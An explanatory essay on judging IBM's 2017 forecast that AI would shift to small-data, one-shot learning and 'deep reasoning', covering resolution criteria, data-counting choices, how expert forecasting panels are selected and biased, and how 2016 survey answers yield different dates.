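# Forecasts that AI will move to one-shot learning and deep reasoning, and how to judge their timing

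## What was forecast, and how to state it so that it can be checked

By the mid-2010s, the most successful artificial intelligence (AI) systems were learning from enormous collections of examples. Many specialists predicted at the time that within about ten years AI would learn from small amounts of data, or even a single example, and would advance from recognising things to "deep reasoning" about them.

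The phrase "deep reasoning" comes from the computer company IBM, which interviewed 30 experts and published the results in March 2017 as *Forward thinking*. The decade they were discussing ends in March 2027 if counted from publication, so about three months remain as of December 2026. Two well-informed people can look at the same AI systems and disagree about whether the forecast was right, because IBM published no rule for deciding. Much of the work in judging such a forecast is writing that rule after the fact without favoring either verdict, which requires some vocabulary.

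### Rules, examples and single examples

Rule-based AI follows rules that people write. Peter Highnam of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave the US Senate the example of tax preparation software. An expert knows that a taxpayer with a certain income and two children may claim a certain credit, a programmer codes that rule, and the software applies it to every return. Such programs, called expert systems, worked well, but Highnam (2019) told the senators that writing the rules by hand is slow and expensive, which limits where people can use the programs.

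Inductive learning means drawing a general rule from examples. An article in Defense Media Network describes a program that learns to tell dogs, cats and rabbits apart from labelled photographs, without being told what a rabbit looks like. The program guesses which animal is in a photograph, makes small adjustments to its internal settings, and repeats this until it gets every photograph in the collection right. It can then recognise pets in new photographs too, which is the inductive part. All machine learning is inductive in this sense, including systems that need a billion examples, so the word "inductive" doesn't indicate how much data a system uses.

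David Kenny, then head of IBM's Watson business, explained in an interview with Leaf for *Fortune* that deep learning is a subset of machine learning. It uses networks of simple calculating units arranged in many layers, and the adjustable strengths of the links between units are called weights. The pet program is a small example of this. Learning is supervised when people label the data, and unsupervised when the program has to find patterns in the data without labels. An article in Communications of the ACM mentions a program that predicts the next frame of a video from the earlier ones. The actual next frame is the right answer, so no one has to label the video.

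One-shot learning is learning a new category or task from a single example, and few-shot learning uses a handful. Digital Tonto's *How IBM Sees the Future of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates why people want systems that can learn this way, with an example from John Smith, an IBM research manager and one of the 30 people interviewed for *Forward thinking*. In visual inspection at a factory, some defects have turned up only once or twice, but the manufacturer still wants the system to catch the next one.

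A program can learn a new class from one example because it has already trained on many examples of other classes. The IBM researcher Eli Schwartz, in *Small-data in the Big-data Era*, divided one-shot learning into two phases, training and then adaptation to new classes. "One shot" refers only to the examples in the second phase, and there may have been a million in the first. In one common method, the first phase uses many pictures of other things to teach a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same kind of thing get similar lists. In the second phase, the network converts one picture of the new class, such as a new defect in a manufactured part, into a list and stores it. When another part comes down the line, the program computes a list from its picture and checks which stored list is closest.

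A large, general first phase of training is now called pretraining. In this phase, a model trains on broad data before it is given a particular task. A language model, for instance, practises predicting the next word across a huge body of text before any company uses it to sort customer complaints. The model can then learn a task from examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives it. This is called in-context learning. If the prompt contains "Keller, Anna" followed by "A. Keller", and then the name "Okafor, James", a capable model writes "J. Okafor". It has picked up the task from one example, and its weights haven't changed. If the user starts afresh without the example, the model retains nothing from it.

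### A shift that had already happened

People sometimes word the prediction as a move from rule-based AI to inductive or one-shot learning. That wording combines the move to inductive learning, which had largely happened by 2017, with the move to one-shot learning, which had not.

By DARPA's account, AI had been moving from rules to learning for some twenty years when IBM's experts spoke, and the agency had paid for a good deal of the research. In the same month as IBM's report, a website republished a talk in which DARPA (2017) divided AI into three waves, starting with handcrafted knowledge. Highnam (2018), in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, dated the handcrafted systems to the 1960s through the 1980s and machine learning from the 1990s to "now", and marked "contextual reasoning" as emerging. DARPA (2018) repeated the dates when it announced a campaign of more than $2 billion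 for the next wave, and described the learning systems as statistical pattern recognisers built from large amounts of data.

Judging the forecast by its combined wording gives the forecasters too much credit. Half of it was already true when it was made, and a reader who sees that AI in 2026 learns from examples may count the whole forecast as correct. The open question in 2017 was how much data AI would need. DARPA (2018) said that training a deep network usually required one to ten billion labelled examples, and that adapting a model to a new setting could take almost as much effort as starting again. That February, the director of a new joint MIT and IBM laboratory said in Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs* (2018) that "we don't yet know how to build" deep learning systems that work with only small amounts of training data.

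Researchers shifted their effort from rules to learning, but rule-based programs stayed in use. Arati Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, described the handcrafted approach as "still advancing and solving hard problems". Late in 2018 Jeff Welser, who ran IBM's Almaden laboratory, reported renewed interest in rules, partly because people can inspect them. If the forecast is read as including the disappearance of rules, that part failed, though the experts probably did not mean that.

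A reader can also be too generous by giving a forecaster credit for predicting only that something will follow deep learning as we know it. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) lists symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning as successive approaches, each hailed as a new age and each superseded by approaches that built on it. On that record, such a prediction is very likely to come true whenever it is made, so a forecaster earns credit only for naming what comes next and when.

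### What IBM published

The slides of *Forward thinking* set out three moves for the coming decade: from big data to small data, from deep learning to deep reasoning, and from supervised to unsupervised learning. IBM used "deep reasoning" to mean AI that goes beyond perception and recognition to making decisions. The slides give no probability, threshold or measure for any of the three moves. The missing probabilities matter because a forecaster can write that AI "will" do something while thinking it 55% likely or 95% likely, and the mistake is far worse at 95% if it fails to happen.

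The full report behind the slides is hard to find today, but a summary survives in IBM's *Sparking the Next Wave of Innovation in AI*, an undated blog post by Cynthya Peranandam about "a new report from IBM" that is evidently the same one. Its wording is softer than that of the slides. It says experts believe that smaller datasets "will also enable AI innovation", and the "also" implies that big data still has a role. Reasoning systems "that require minimal training" are described as the ultimate goal rather than a prediction. The post says completely unsupervised learning "might be a far-fetched goal" and favours techniques that need less labour. It singles out transfer learning, in which engineers apply a trained model to a new kind of problem with little extra training.

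IBM's post gives no target date. It places powerful assistants in the "near-future" and the full impact of AI possibly "years away". The post doesn't use the term "one-shot learning", but IBM's people did soon afterwards. When asked about learning from few examples in December 2018, Welser answered in SiliconANGLE's *IBM on what's coming in AI* that the company was really going after "one-shot or few-shot learning". Smith, whose factory example appears above, called it a new technique in 2019. Since one of the original experts and the head of a major IBM laboratory were both talking that way within two years, it is reasonable to interpret "small data" as including the goal of learning from one example. But this is an interpretation, and "IBM's experts predicted one-shot learning by 2027" is a stronger claim than anything in the slides or the post.

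IBM also had a business reason to want AI that could learn from small data. A speaker from the company told CVPR Daily (2018), the newspaper of a computer-vision conference, that deep learning did well on a small number of problems with large data, while IBM's corporate customers had "a very large number of small data problems". Welser described the engineering side of the same problem in Xconomy's *A.I. in 2019*, where he called labelling examples by hand the biggest bottleneck in scaling up the training of such software. These motives suggest that some of what reads as prediction was a research agenda with no deadline, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

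Others made similar predictions in more definite terms. In *The Future of AI Will Be About Less Data, Not More*, Wilson, Daugherty and Davenport predicted that businesses would make the change within five years. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, first run in 2016, described a one-shot learning task and asked researchers when AI would be able to do it. Someone else has to restate IBM's prediction before it can be checked.

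### Three statements in place of one

The forecast bundles several claims, and they can come apart. They are easier to judge as three statements:

1. A trained system can learn a new thing from one example.
2. Building a system takes less data than it did.
3. AI reasons and decides as well as recognises.

IBM's third move, from supervised to unsupervised learning, does not need a separate statement, because the second statement includes the question of whether unlabelled data count.

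Splitting the forecast also guards against overestimating the chance that all of it comes true. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 gave the three statements probabilities of 80%, 50% and 70%. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28%, even though each is at least an even bet. They are probably not independent, since one advance might bring about several of them, but the chance of all three still cannot exceed the lowest figure, 50%.

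To be checkable, each statement needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule, ideally set in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true. The criterion must specify what to measure, the threshold, the deadline, who judges, and whether the technology must be widely used or only feasible. IBM specified none of these, so a fair judge should try both a lenient criterion and a demanding one and see whether the verdict changes. The table gives one of each for every statement.

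| Statement | Measure | Loose criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained system learns a new thing from one example | Accuracy on fresh cases after one example | One research system reaches 90% when choosing among five new categories | Systems in ordinary use match people who saw the same example, on new tasks as well as new categories, and retain what they learned |
| Building a system takes less data | Data needed to reach a fixed accuracy | The labelled examples needed for a new task fall from millions to hundreds | All training data, pretraining included, falls a millionfold |
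| AI reasons and decides as well as recognises | Success on unfamiliar problems with several dependent steps | A learned system matches qualified people in one field | Learned systems match them in most professional fields, reliably, and organisations act on the systems' decisions |

The deadline for all six is the end of March 2027. A generous judge might read "the next decade" as the 2020s and wait until the end of 2029, but that adds almost three years to a ten-year forecast, and people tend to propose such extensions after a forecast has failed. It also matters which event has to happen by the deadline, because a laboratory may have a working system months before it publishes a result, and customers may wait years more. The natural event to use is a published result for the loose criteria and common use for the strict ones.

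IBM should not judge its own forecast, because it sells AI. For the loose criteria, a published result that outsiders have reproduced is enough. The strict criteria need an independent evaluator with fresh test material, and a survey of how organisations actually use the systems, which test scores can't show.

Every criterion must also have been unmet in March 2017. If a system already satisfied it then, meeting it in 2026 is not evidence of foresight. Loose criteria often fail this check, and a judge of one-shot learning in particular should look for laboratory demonstrations older than the forecast.

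### One example, two verdicts

In a version of Smith's factory example with invented numbers, an engineer shows one photograph of a scratched casing to a model pretrained on a billion pictures of ordinary objects. The model then flags 90% of scratched casings and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. By any lenient standard, this is one-shot learning and a considerable success.

Suppose that one casing in a thousand has a scratch, and that 100,000 casings pass the camera. A hundred have scratches, and the system catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound casings. An inspector who checks all 5,085 flagged casings finds a real scratch in fewer than 2% of them. If the criterion is that a manufacturer could rely on the system, it fails badly. The two judges reach different verdicts on the same model because one measured how many defects it caught and the other measured how many of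 its alarms were correct.

The number of categories matters in the same way. A program that guesses at random is right 20% of the time with five categories and 1% of the time with a hundred. A reported accuracy means little without the number of categories, so the loose criterion sets it at five.

People disagree more deeply about what "learn" means. A model that reformats "Okafor, James" after seeing one example can do the task only while the example stays in the prompt. This counts as learning if learning means any change in what a system can do, but not if the change has to last, because the model's weights are the same as before. The strict criterion requires a lasting change. The looser definition makes practical sense for a company that can attach the example to every request, since it has little reason to care where the knowledge is stored. But most people would not say that an employee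 had learned an instruction if they had to read it again before each customer.

"New thing" is also ambiguous. A model's pretraining data, drawn from a large part of the internet, may already include thousands of examples of scratched casings. The engineer's photograph would then only indicate which already learned category she means. To rule this out, a test needs material that did not exist when training ended, such as an invented symbol or a product made last week.

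### Which data to count

The second statement has a good numerical target, though it comes from DARPA rather than IBM. *Learning with Less Labeling*, DARPA's description of a research programme it launched in 2018, aimed to cut the labelled data needed to build a model by six or more orders of magnitude, and to adapt a model to new conditions with tens to hundreds of labelled examples. *Reducing the data demands of machine learning is the focus of DARPA initiative* (Daigle, 2018) reported that the programme manager, Wade Shen, described the goals as a "millionfold" reduction for building a model from scratch and a reduction from millions of examples to hundreds for adapting one. DARPA's starting figure was 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ labelled examples, so a millionfold cut would leave 1,000 to 10,000. These targets were still far from one-shot learning. A system that needs 200 examples of a new object would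 meet the adaptation target but fail the first statement.

A factor like "millionfold" also depends on the accuracy at which systems are compared. Suppose an older system reaches 90% accuracy after a million examples and 95% after ten million, while a newer one reaches 90% after a thousand and 95% after five million. Data efficiency, the performance a system gains from a given amount of data, has then improved a thousandfold at 90% accuracy but only twofold at 95%. A judge who compares the systems at a single accuracy can therefore pick the verdict by picking the accuracy. This is a good reason to report learning curves, which plot performance against the number of examples. A report on rapid learning from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) stressed the importance of doing so.

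Whether the forecast came true can also depend on whether pretraining data counts. For example, a task might have needed 10⁹ labelled examples in 2017, while a later model pretrains on 10¹² unlabelled items and then needs only 100 labelled examples for the same task. The data requirement has fallen ten-million-fold, well past DARPA's target, if only labelled examples count, but has risen a thousandfold if pretraining data counts too. The same facts could therefore show that the forecast "from big data to small data" was correct or that the reverse happened.

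A compromise is to divide the pretraining data among all the tasks that use it. If K tasks share a pretraining run of P items, and each needs a further *a* examples, the data per task come to P/K + *a*. With the numbers above, this drops below the old 10⁹ once about a thousand tasks share the model. This is a sensible way for a company to think about cost, but a less convincing test of the forecast, because the result depends on how popular the model is, and a model does not learn more efficiently when more people use it. The formula also counts a word of text and a labelled photograph as equal units, which they are not.

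The strict count includes a model's pretraining data, on the grounds that people manage without a trillion examples, but it should then include a child's earlier experience too. Welser told SiliconANGLE that a child hears "that's a car" only a few times but sees a great many cars that nobody names, so when the mother says "No, that's a truck", the child already has a lot of unlabelled experience to apply the correction to. The totals for the model and the child may still differ enormously, and data efficiency is about that comparison. Labels are the better unit for IBM's customers, who had to pay for them, while total data is the better unit for judging whether machines have come to learn from as little data as people do.

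### What counts as reasoning

The third statement is the vaguest, and the check against March 2017 matters most for it. If "making decisions" is enough to count as reasoning, tax software had already met the criterion for decades, since it decides what people owe. Prabhakar described reasoning in almost the same way, as "to plan and to decide", though her slides at least separated it from perceiving, learning and abstracting. The criterion has to be limited to systems that learned their skill and to problems that recognition alone cannot solve.

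That second condition is hard to enforce. The article in Communications of the ACM illustrates common sense with the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too ..." People know at once that "it" is the suitcase. A program could give the same answer either by working out which object would have to be larger or by having read many sentences about things that do not fit into containers. The table uses unfamiliar problems with several steps, each of which depends on the one before, because a program is less likely to solve these from familiarity.

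The threshold matters a great deal when a problem takes several steps. Suppose a system gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes. It will complete about 90% of two-step problems but only about 36% of twenty-step problems. With a pass mark of 80%, it would count as able to reason only if the examiner set short problems. A system that notices and corrects its errors would do better, and that ability is arguably a large part of what "deep" ought to mean.

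Welser offered a different test when he told the same interviewer that AI was "really bad at determining causation". A rooster's crow accompanies the sunrise but does not cause it. A system that has learned only correlations can predict the dawn from the crow, but it will be wrong about what happens if the farmer sells the rooster. Decisions are also interventions, so a medical program that predicts which patients recover may still be a poor guide to whom to treat. The strict criterion includes organisations acting on the decisions because that is when mistaking correlation for cause becomes harmful.

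It is unclear whether IBM's experts were forecasting only a result or also the method that would produce it. "From deep learning to deep reasoning" can mean that AI will come to reason, or that deep learning will give way to another method that does the reasoning. The renewed interest in rules at IBM shows that people there had such methods in mind. If deep networks turn out to reason, the forecast is right on the first reading and wrong on the second. "From big data to small data" is ambiguous in the same way, since the ability to learn from one example might come from larger pretraining. The criteria in the table score only results. That is the more charitable choice, and probably the more useful one, because people who plan around a forecast need to know what machines will be able to do. But a forecaster who predicts the right result and expects the opposite method has shown less understanding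 than the score suggests, and deserves less trust on the next question.

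## Who was asked, and how expert panels are chosen

Of the 30 interviewees IBM listed, 19 worked at IBM. Their forecast can still turn out right, but it is weaker evidence of what specialists in general expected in 2017 than the phrase "30 experts" suggests. The choice of panel can move a forecast by decades. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at every task. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected this 44 years sooner than those who took theirs in North America. The published date combined both groups, so it depended on how many of each replied.

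Organisers can form a panel in five main ways. They can interview people they have picked, survey every author at certain conferences, run a Delphi survey in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own, open the questions to anyone who counts as informed, or keep a standing panel that answers new questions every month. They often mix these methods.

### Hand-picked interviews

An interviewer can ask why someone expects a change and follow up on unexpected answers, so interviews are a good way to learn which problems specialists consider open. The three moves IBM forecast (to small data, to reasoning, and to learning without labels) are a sensible list of the open problems of 2017.

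Interviews are much worse for estimating dates and proportions. IBM picked the 30 people itself, so nobody can say which larger population they represent. Agreement between the 11 outsiders and IBM's own staff would have been a useful check, but IBM's blog post reports what "experts believe" as a single view, so readers can't tell whether the two groups agreed.

IBM's business interest in small data is a reason for caution even if its researchers answered honestly. People who take a job working on a problem usually already think it is important and solvable. But employees also know what their laboratory is about to try, which outsiders don't. Their forecasts are therefore decent evidence of where the laboratory's effort will go, but poor evidence of whether that effort will succeed by a given year.

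Colleagues also read the same papers and hear the same talks, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a simple formula for what this costs. If *n* people each make an estimate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average of this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 30 people and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 30 ÷ 9.7, or about three independent people. The 0.3 is invented, since IBM published nothing from which to estimate it. For any panel, the result approaches 1 ÷ *r* as *n* grows, so adding people from the same circle hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.3, even ten thousand experts are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

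### Surveying everyone who published

Grace and colleagues ran the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in May and June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The organisers chose the conferences but not the individuals, and they knew how many people did not reply, neither of which is true of IBM's interviews.

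Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, did much the same in late 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the two conferences and got 524 responses. They could use only 296 of these, which came from 11% of the people contacted. Of the other respondents, 214 had not answered the forecasting questions, and two had typed unintelligible text. The remaining twelve had given probabilities that fell for later years, but the chance that something will have happened by a certain date cannot fall as the date gets later.

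For the 2023 edition of ESPAI, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) widened the list to six publication venues. They collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses no longer worked. They received 2,778 responses from the remaining 18,459.

Defining experts by a conference list is transparent but crude. It includes doctoral students with one accepted paper but excludes engineers whose companies keep their methods secret. It also excludes most roboticists and cognitive scientists, who might have had useful views on learning from one example. Some evidence suggests that this narrowness had little effect on the results. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked a broader group of AI and robotics experts a similar question about human-level AI, and Grace and colleagues found that the answers fell within eight years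 of those in their own survey. In 2023 respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. But the 2017 comparison covers only one question, and the groups could differ on narrower ones.

ESPAI randomly assigns each respondent a subset of its questions. In 2023, each respondent received four of 39 tasks, so each task drew around 250 estimates. In 2016, a milestone (a described capability for which respondents give a date or probability) could draw as few as 24.

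Random assignment prevents enthusiasts for one-shot learning from choosing the question about it, but it also sends that question to people who have never worked on the subject. It therefore suits readers who want the view of the whole field better than those who want the view of the few dozen people who know the problem best. Nobody has shown which group predicts dates more accurately.

### Delphi surveys and open calls

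Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, organises it. For the eleventh survey, 74 experts in subcommittees drew up 702 topics across seven fields, according to NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019). NISTEP opened the questionnaire on 20 February 2019 and had 6,697 respondents by 25 March. In May and June it showed them the first-round totals and asked them to reconsider, and 5,352 people answered again.

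According to the education and science ministry, MEXT, NISTEP built this panel around a core of about 2,000 specialists it had already appointed. It then turned to about 80 learned societies and similar bodies, and finally made a broad appeal that reached some 130,000 people through researchmap, a national directory of researchers.

That outer ring is effectively an open canvass. A broad appeal is cheap and reaches people the organiser would not have thought to invite. But respondents select themselves, and the organiser cannot calculate a meaningful response rate. Even if all 6,697 respondents had come from the researchmap list, the rate would have been about 5%, so the true rate for that ring must be lower. The responses also leaned heavily towards universities, where MEXT placed 69% of first-round respondents, compared with 16% in public bodies and 11% in companies.

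In the twelfth survey, which NISTEP ran in 2024, respondents could choose freely among 836 topics, according to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office. Unlike ESPAI's random assignment, this lets specialists answer on their own subjects, including people whose careers depend on those subjects.

Selection also affected the list of topics. The 74 experts chose developments that they considered vital and expected to see by 2050, so they had already judged each topic likely to happen before the 6,697 respondents saw it. Respondents could still disagree, but a questionnaire limited to developments that experts expect is poorly suited to measuring how often experts are too optimistic.

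A Delphi survey is defined by its second round, in which people who know the subject are expected to keep their answers and people who were guessing are expected to move towards the group. NISTEP found that answers did converge in its 2014 survey, above all on timing. For about a fifth of the topics, the expected date moved later by two or three years. Only 1,933 of the 4,309 first-round respondents took part in the second round, so some of the difference between rounds could come from people dropping out rather than changing their minds. NISTEP examined the two effects separately.

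Convergence between rounds is easy to overrate. Suppose that first-round answers for some capability run from 2022 to 2045, and second-round answers from 2027 to 2035. The panel looks much surer, but its members have seen only each other's answers and no new evidence about the technology. In the formula above, the second round raises *r*. A dissenter who sees only totals learns that others disagree but not why, and may give up a correct view. NISTEP had the same worry, and based its 2014 analysis on the first round to avoid losing far-sighted minority opinions.

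### A standing panel with proven forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 1,400 members of the general public and 60 "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site.

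LEAP's organisers wanted prominent people whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. They drew up lists of much-cited authors, people with top-rated conference papers, contributors to the largest AI models, technical staff at well-funded companies and researchers at think tanks. They added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. They also let invitees recommend others, which brought in 172 more names. Such recommendations usually fill a panel with friends who agree with each other, so the organisers asked each invitee to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

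Members receive five or six questions a month. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90, excluding time away from the page. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The 2023 ESPAI, by comparison, paid $50 for a questionnaire that its organisers estimated would take about 16 minutes.

Unlike IBM's forecast, the panel lets its organisers tell a change of opinion from a change of membership, because the same people keep answering. It also lets them eventually score each member and see whose long-range forecasts deserve attention, because every question comes with a resolution criterion.

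A standing panel has weaknesses. Members get bored or busy, and the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, though by only 4% after that. Members can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the organisers report results, so LEAP's forecasts may converge over several years, as a Delphi survey's are meant to. LEAP's panel is also made up of people whom policymakers would consult, so it is not a sample of the people who do the research.

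### The people who did not answer

Most people ignore invitations to forecast AI.

| Panel | People approached | People who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 follow-up | 2,652 | 524, of which 296 usable | 20%, or 11% usable |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| LEAP, experts on its own lists | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |

Recruits from outside those lists bring LEAP's total to 339. Of the people on the lists, 11% of the policy specialists took part but only 3.5% of those from industry.

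A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't. Suppose that half of the 18,459 authors contacted in 2023 expected some capability within ten years, and that these optimists were keener to talk about the future, so 20% of them replied, compared with 10% of the others. The survey would have received 1,846 optimistic answers and 923 pessimistic ones, for a total of 2,769, which is almost exactly the number it actually received. It would have reported that two-thirds of researchers expected the capability when only half did, and the number of responses would not have revealed the error.

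The organisers use several methods to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong feelings about the topic. One is to reveal little about the survey in the invitation. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. In 2023 Grace and colleagues said only that it concerned "the future of AI progress", although their e-mails linked to the earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could find out more. Another method is to offer payment, which attracts people who feel less strongly. In a trial with a tenth of the addresses, they offered a reward to half of the recipients. That half replied at a substantially higher rate, so they then offered it to everyone.

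Survey researchers can also compare the people who replied with those who didn't. In 2016 the two groups differed little in seniority, citations, gender or country of origin. The 2023 comparison found larger gaps, using random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. In 2019, respondents were also more likely to be academics and had fewer citations than non-respondents. These surveys therefore underrepresent people who work at companies, whereas IBM's panel drew most heavily on a single company.

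Such gaps in response rates affect the average forecast only to the extent that the groups hold different opinions. In 2023, people in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. If they made up 40% of the invitations, they would be about 34% of the respondents. Those who had studied in Asia predicted human-level AI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. If the two groups are roughly the same people, restoring the missing six percentage points would make the average forecast about eight months earlier, which is negligible for a forecast that spans decades.

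The comparison works only for traits that someone can look up, and no public record shows whether a researcher is an optimist. Grace and colleagues partly address this problem. Only 7.6% of their respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so people with a cause can't have dominated the survey. But people can lean toward optimism or pessimism without having thought much about the question.

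LEAP's organisers also adjusted the results to account for who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical and social movement in which many people work on risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to people with Effective Altruism ties and more to laboratory staff until the panel roughly matched the invitation list, and the overall results barely changed. The method assumes that laboratory staff who joined think like those who declined, which is doubtful because the people who know most about unreleased systems are probably the least free to discuss them.

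A forecast may also change between two surveys merely because different people answered, and surveying the same people again avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. As a group, these 49 put the date when AI would outperform people at every task 14 years later than they had in 2016, while the dates from the two full samples were only two years apart. But the group was too small for the shift to be statistically significant, and it may not have been representative. Of those who replied to the second invitation, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply.

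### Knowing a field and forecasting it

A researcher who works on few-shot learning knows exactly why current methods fail, but that knowledge may not help them predict when someone will fix those methods. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The best-known evidence on whether expertise improves forecasts comes from political science, where Philip Tetlock found over many years that experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

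In reply, Grace and colleagues pointed out that progress in many areas of technology has been impressively regular over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable. An expert who knows the trends can extend them, which is harder to do in politics. They also noted that an average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess. This second point is correct, but it depends on the errors being partly independent, and researchers who attend the same conferences tend to miss the same breakthroughs.

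If the 7.6% figure means that few respondents had thought hard about timing, then few had an agenda to promote, but few had done the work that a careful forecast requires. It is hard to find respondents who have done that work and have no agenda. LEAP is in a better position on effort, because its median expert spent roughly eight minutes on each question and its median superforecaster about twice that. The superforecasters also have a record of accuracy, but they earned it mainly by forecasting geopolitical events no more than a few years ahead, and that skill may not carry over to machine learning. So far the two groups have mostly agreed about AI, so the choice between them has mattered less than one might expect.

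### What 3, 24 or 250 answers can show

When each person in a survey answers only some of the questions, the total number of respondents can be much larger than the number who answered any one question. If 49 people each answered four of 32 questions, each question would get about six answers on average.

Suppose three researchers, drawn at random from a large field, are asked how many years some capability will take, and they answer 5, 12 and 40. Half the field would give answers below the field's median, so each researcher has an even chance of doing so. The range from 5 to 40 misses the median only if all three answers are below it or all three are above it, and each of those outcomes has a probability of 1/8. The range therefore has a 75% chance of containing the median, even though it spans 35 years.

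If 24 answers are drawn at random from a population and sorted by size, the range from the 7th to the 18th contains the population's median about 98% of the time. It misses only if six or fewer answers fall below the median, or six or fewer fall above it. This range covers roughly the middle half of the answers, which for AI forecasts can still span decades. With 250 answers, the range from the 110th to the 141st contains the median about 95% of the time and is far narrower.

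These figures are correct only if each answer is equally likely to be earlier or later than the field's true median. That requires every member of the field to have had the same chance of ending up in the sample. In the invented case above, keen optimists made up two-thirds of the people who replied, so each answer has a two-in-three chance of being earlier than the true median, and the figures change.

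| Answers | Range | Contains the median if the sample is random | Contains it if two-thirds of replies come from the early half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lowest to highest | 75% | 67% |
| 24 | 7th to 18th | 98% | 74% |
| 250 | 110th to 141st | 95% | Under 0.1% |

The bias hardly matters with three answers, because the range is so wide that it usually includes the median. It matters much more with 250, because they give a narrow range around the wrong date, which makes that date look trustworthy. The 2023 survey's 15% response rate is therefore a more serious limitation than having only 250 estimates for a task, and the tests for response bias deserve more attention than the number of respondents.

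Readers can't use either column for IBM's 30 interviews, because nobody knows how likely IBM was to pick someone who expected small data to win.

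## Reading the dates that experts gave for one-shot learning

IBM's interviewees gave no date for one-shot learning, but the researchers who answered the 2016 ESPAI did. People usually quote their forecast as 2024, though the same answers also support 2025 and 2033, and none of the three dates comes from an error. To use any of them, a reader has to know how the organisers asked the question and calculated a date from the answers.

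### The platypus question

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the one-shot learning task. The system sees one labelled picture of a new object and must then recognise that object in real scenes as well as a typical person can. In the survey's example, the system sees one picture of a platypus and then has to pick out platypuses in nature photos, in a wide variety of settings. It may train beforehand on labelled pictures of other objects.

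This is harder than choosing among five new categories, because the system has to match a person and the photos can show almost anything. It is easier than the strict criterion for one-shot learning set out earlier, because it covers only objects and does not require practical use. The organisers told respondents that deep networks often needed hundreds of examples per category, and cited three papers, two of them on early attempts at one-shot learning. So respondents knew that laboratory work had begun, and were estimating how long it would take to reach human performance.

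The experts were also estimating when the task would become "feasible", which the organisers defined as the point when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. If such a laboratory could have built the system in 2024 but worked on chatbots instead, a forecast of 2024 would be right even though no paper or product showed it.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues changed the wording in 2019 to ask when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which outsiders can check. But a milestone can be feasible for years before anyone achieves it, so their dates should be later than the 2016 dates even if no researcher had changed their mind.

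### Eight years or seventeen

The 2016 survey asked a random half of its respondents how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). It asked the other half how likely each task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing).

For one-shot learning, the people who supplied years gave median answers of 4.5, 8 and 20. The people who supplied probabilities gave medians of 25%, 60% and 90%. If both groups had the same beliefs, these should be points on roughly the same curve, and they aren't. In the first set of answers, ten years falls between 8 years (50%) and 20 years (90%). A straight line between those points gives

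50% + (10 − 8) ÷ (20 − 8) × 40% ≈ 57%

for the chance within ten years. The people who were asked for that chance directly said 25%. Going the other way, their answers reach 50% after about 17 years, in 2033, while the other group's answers reach it after eight, in 2024.

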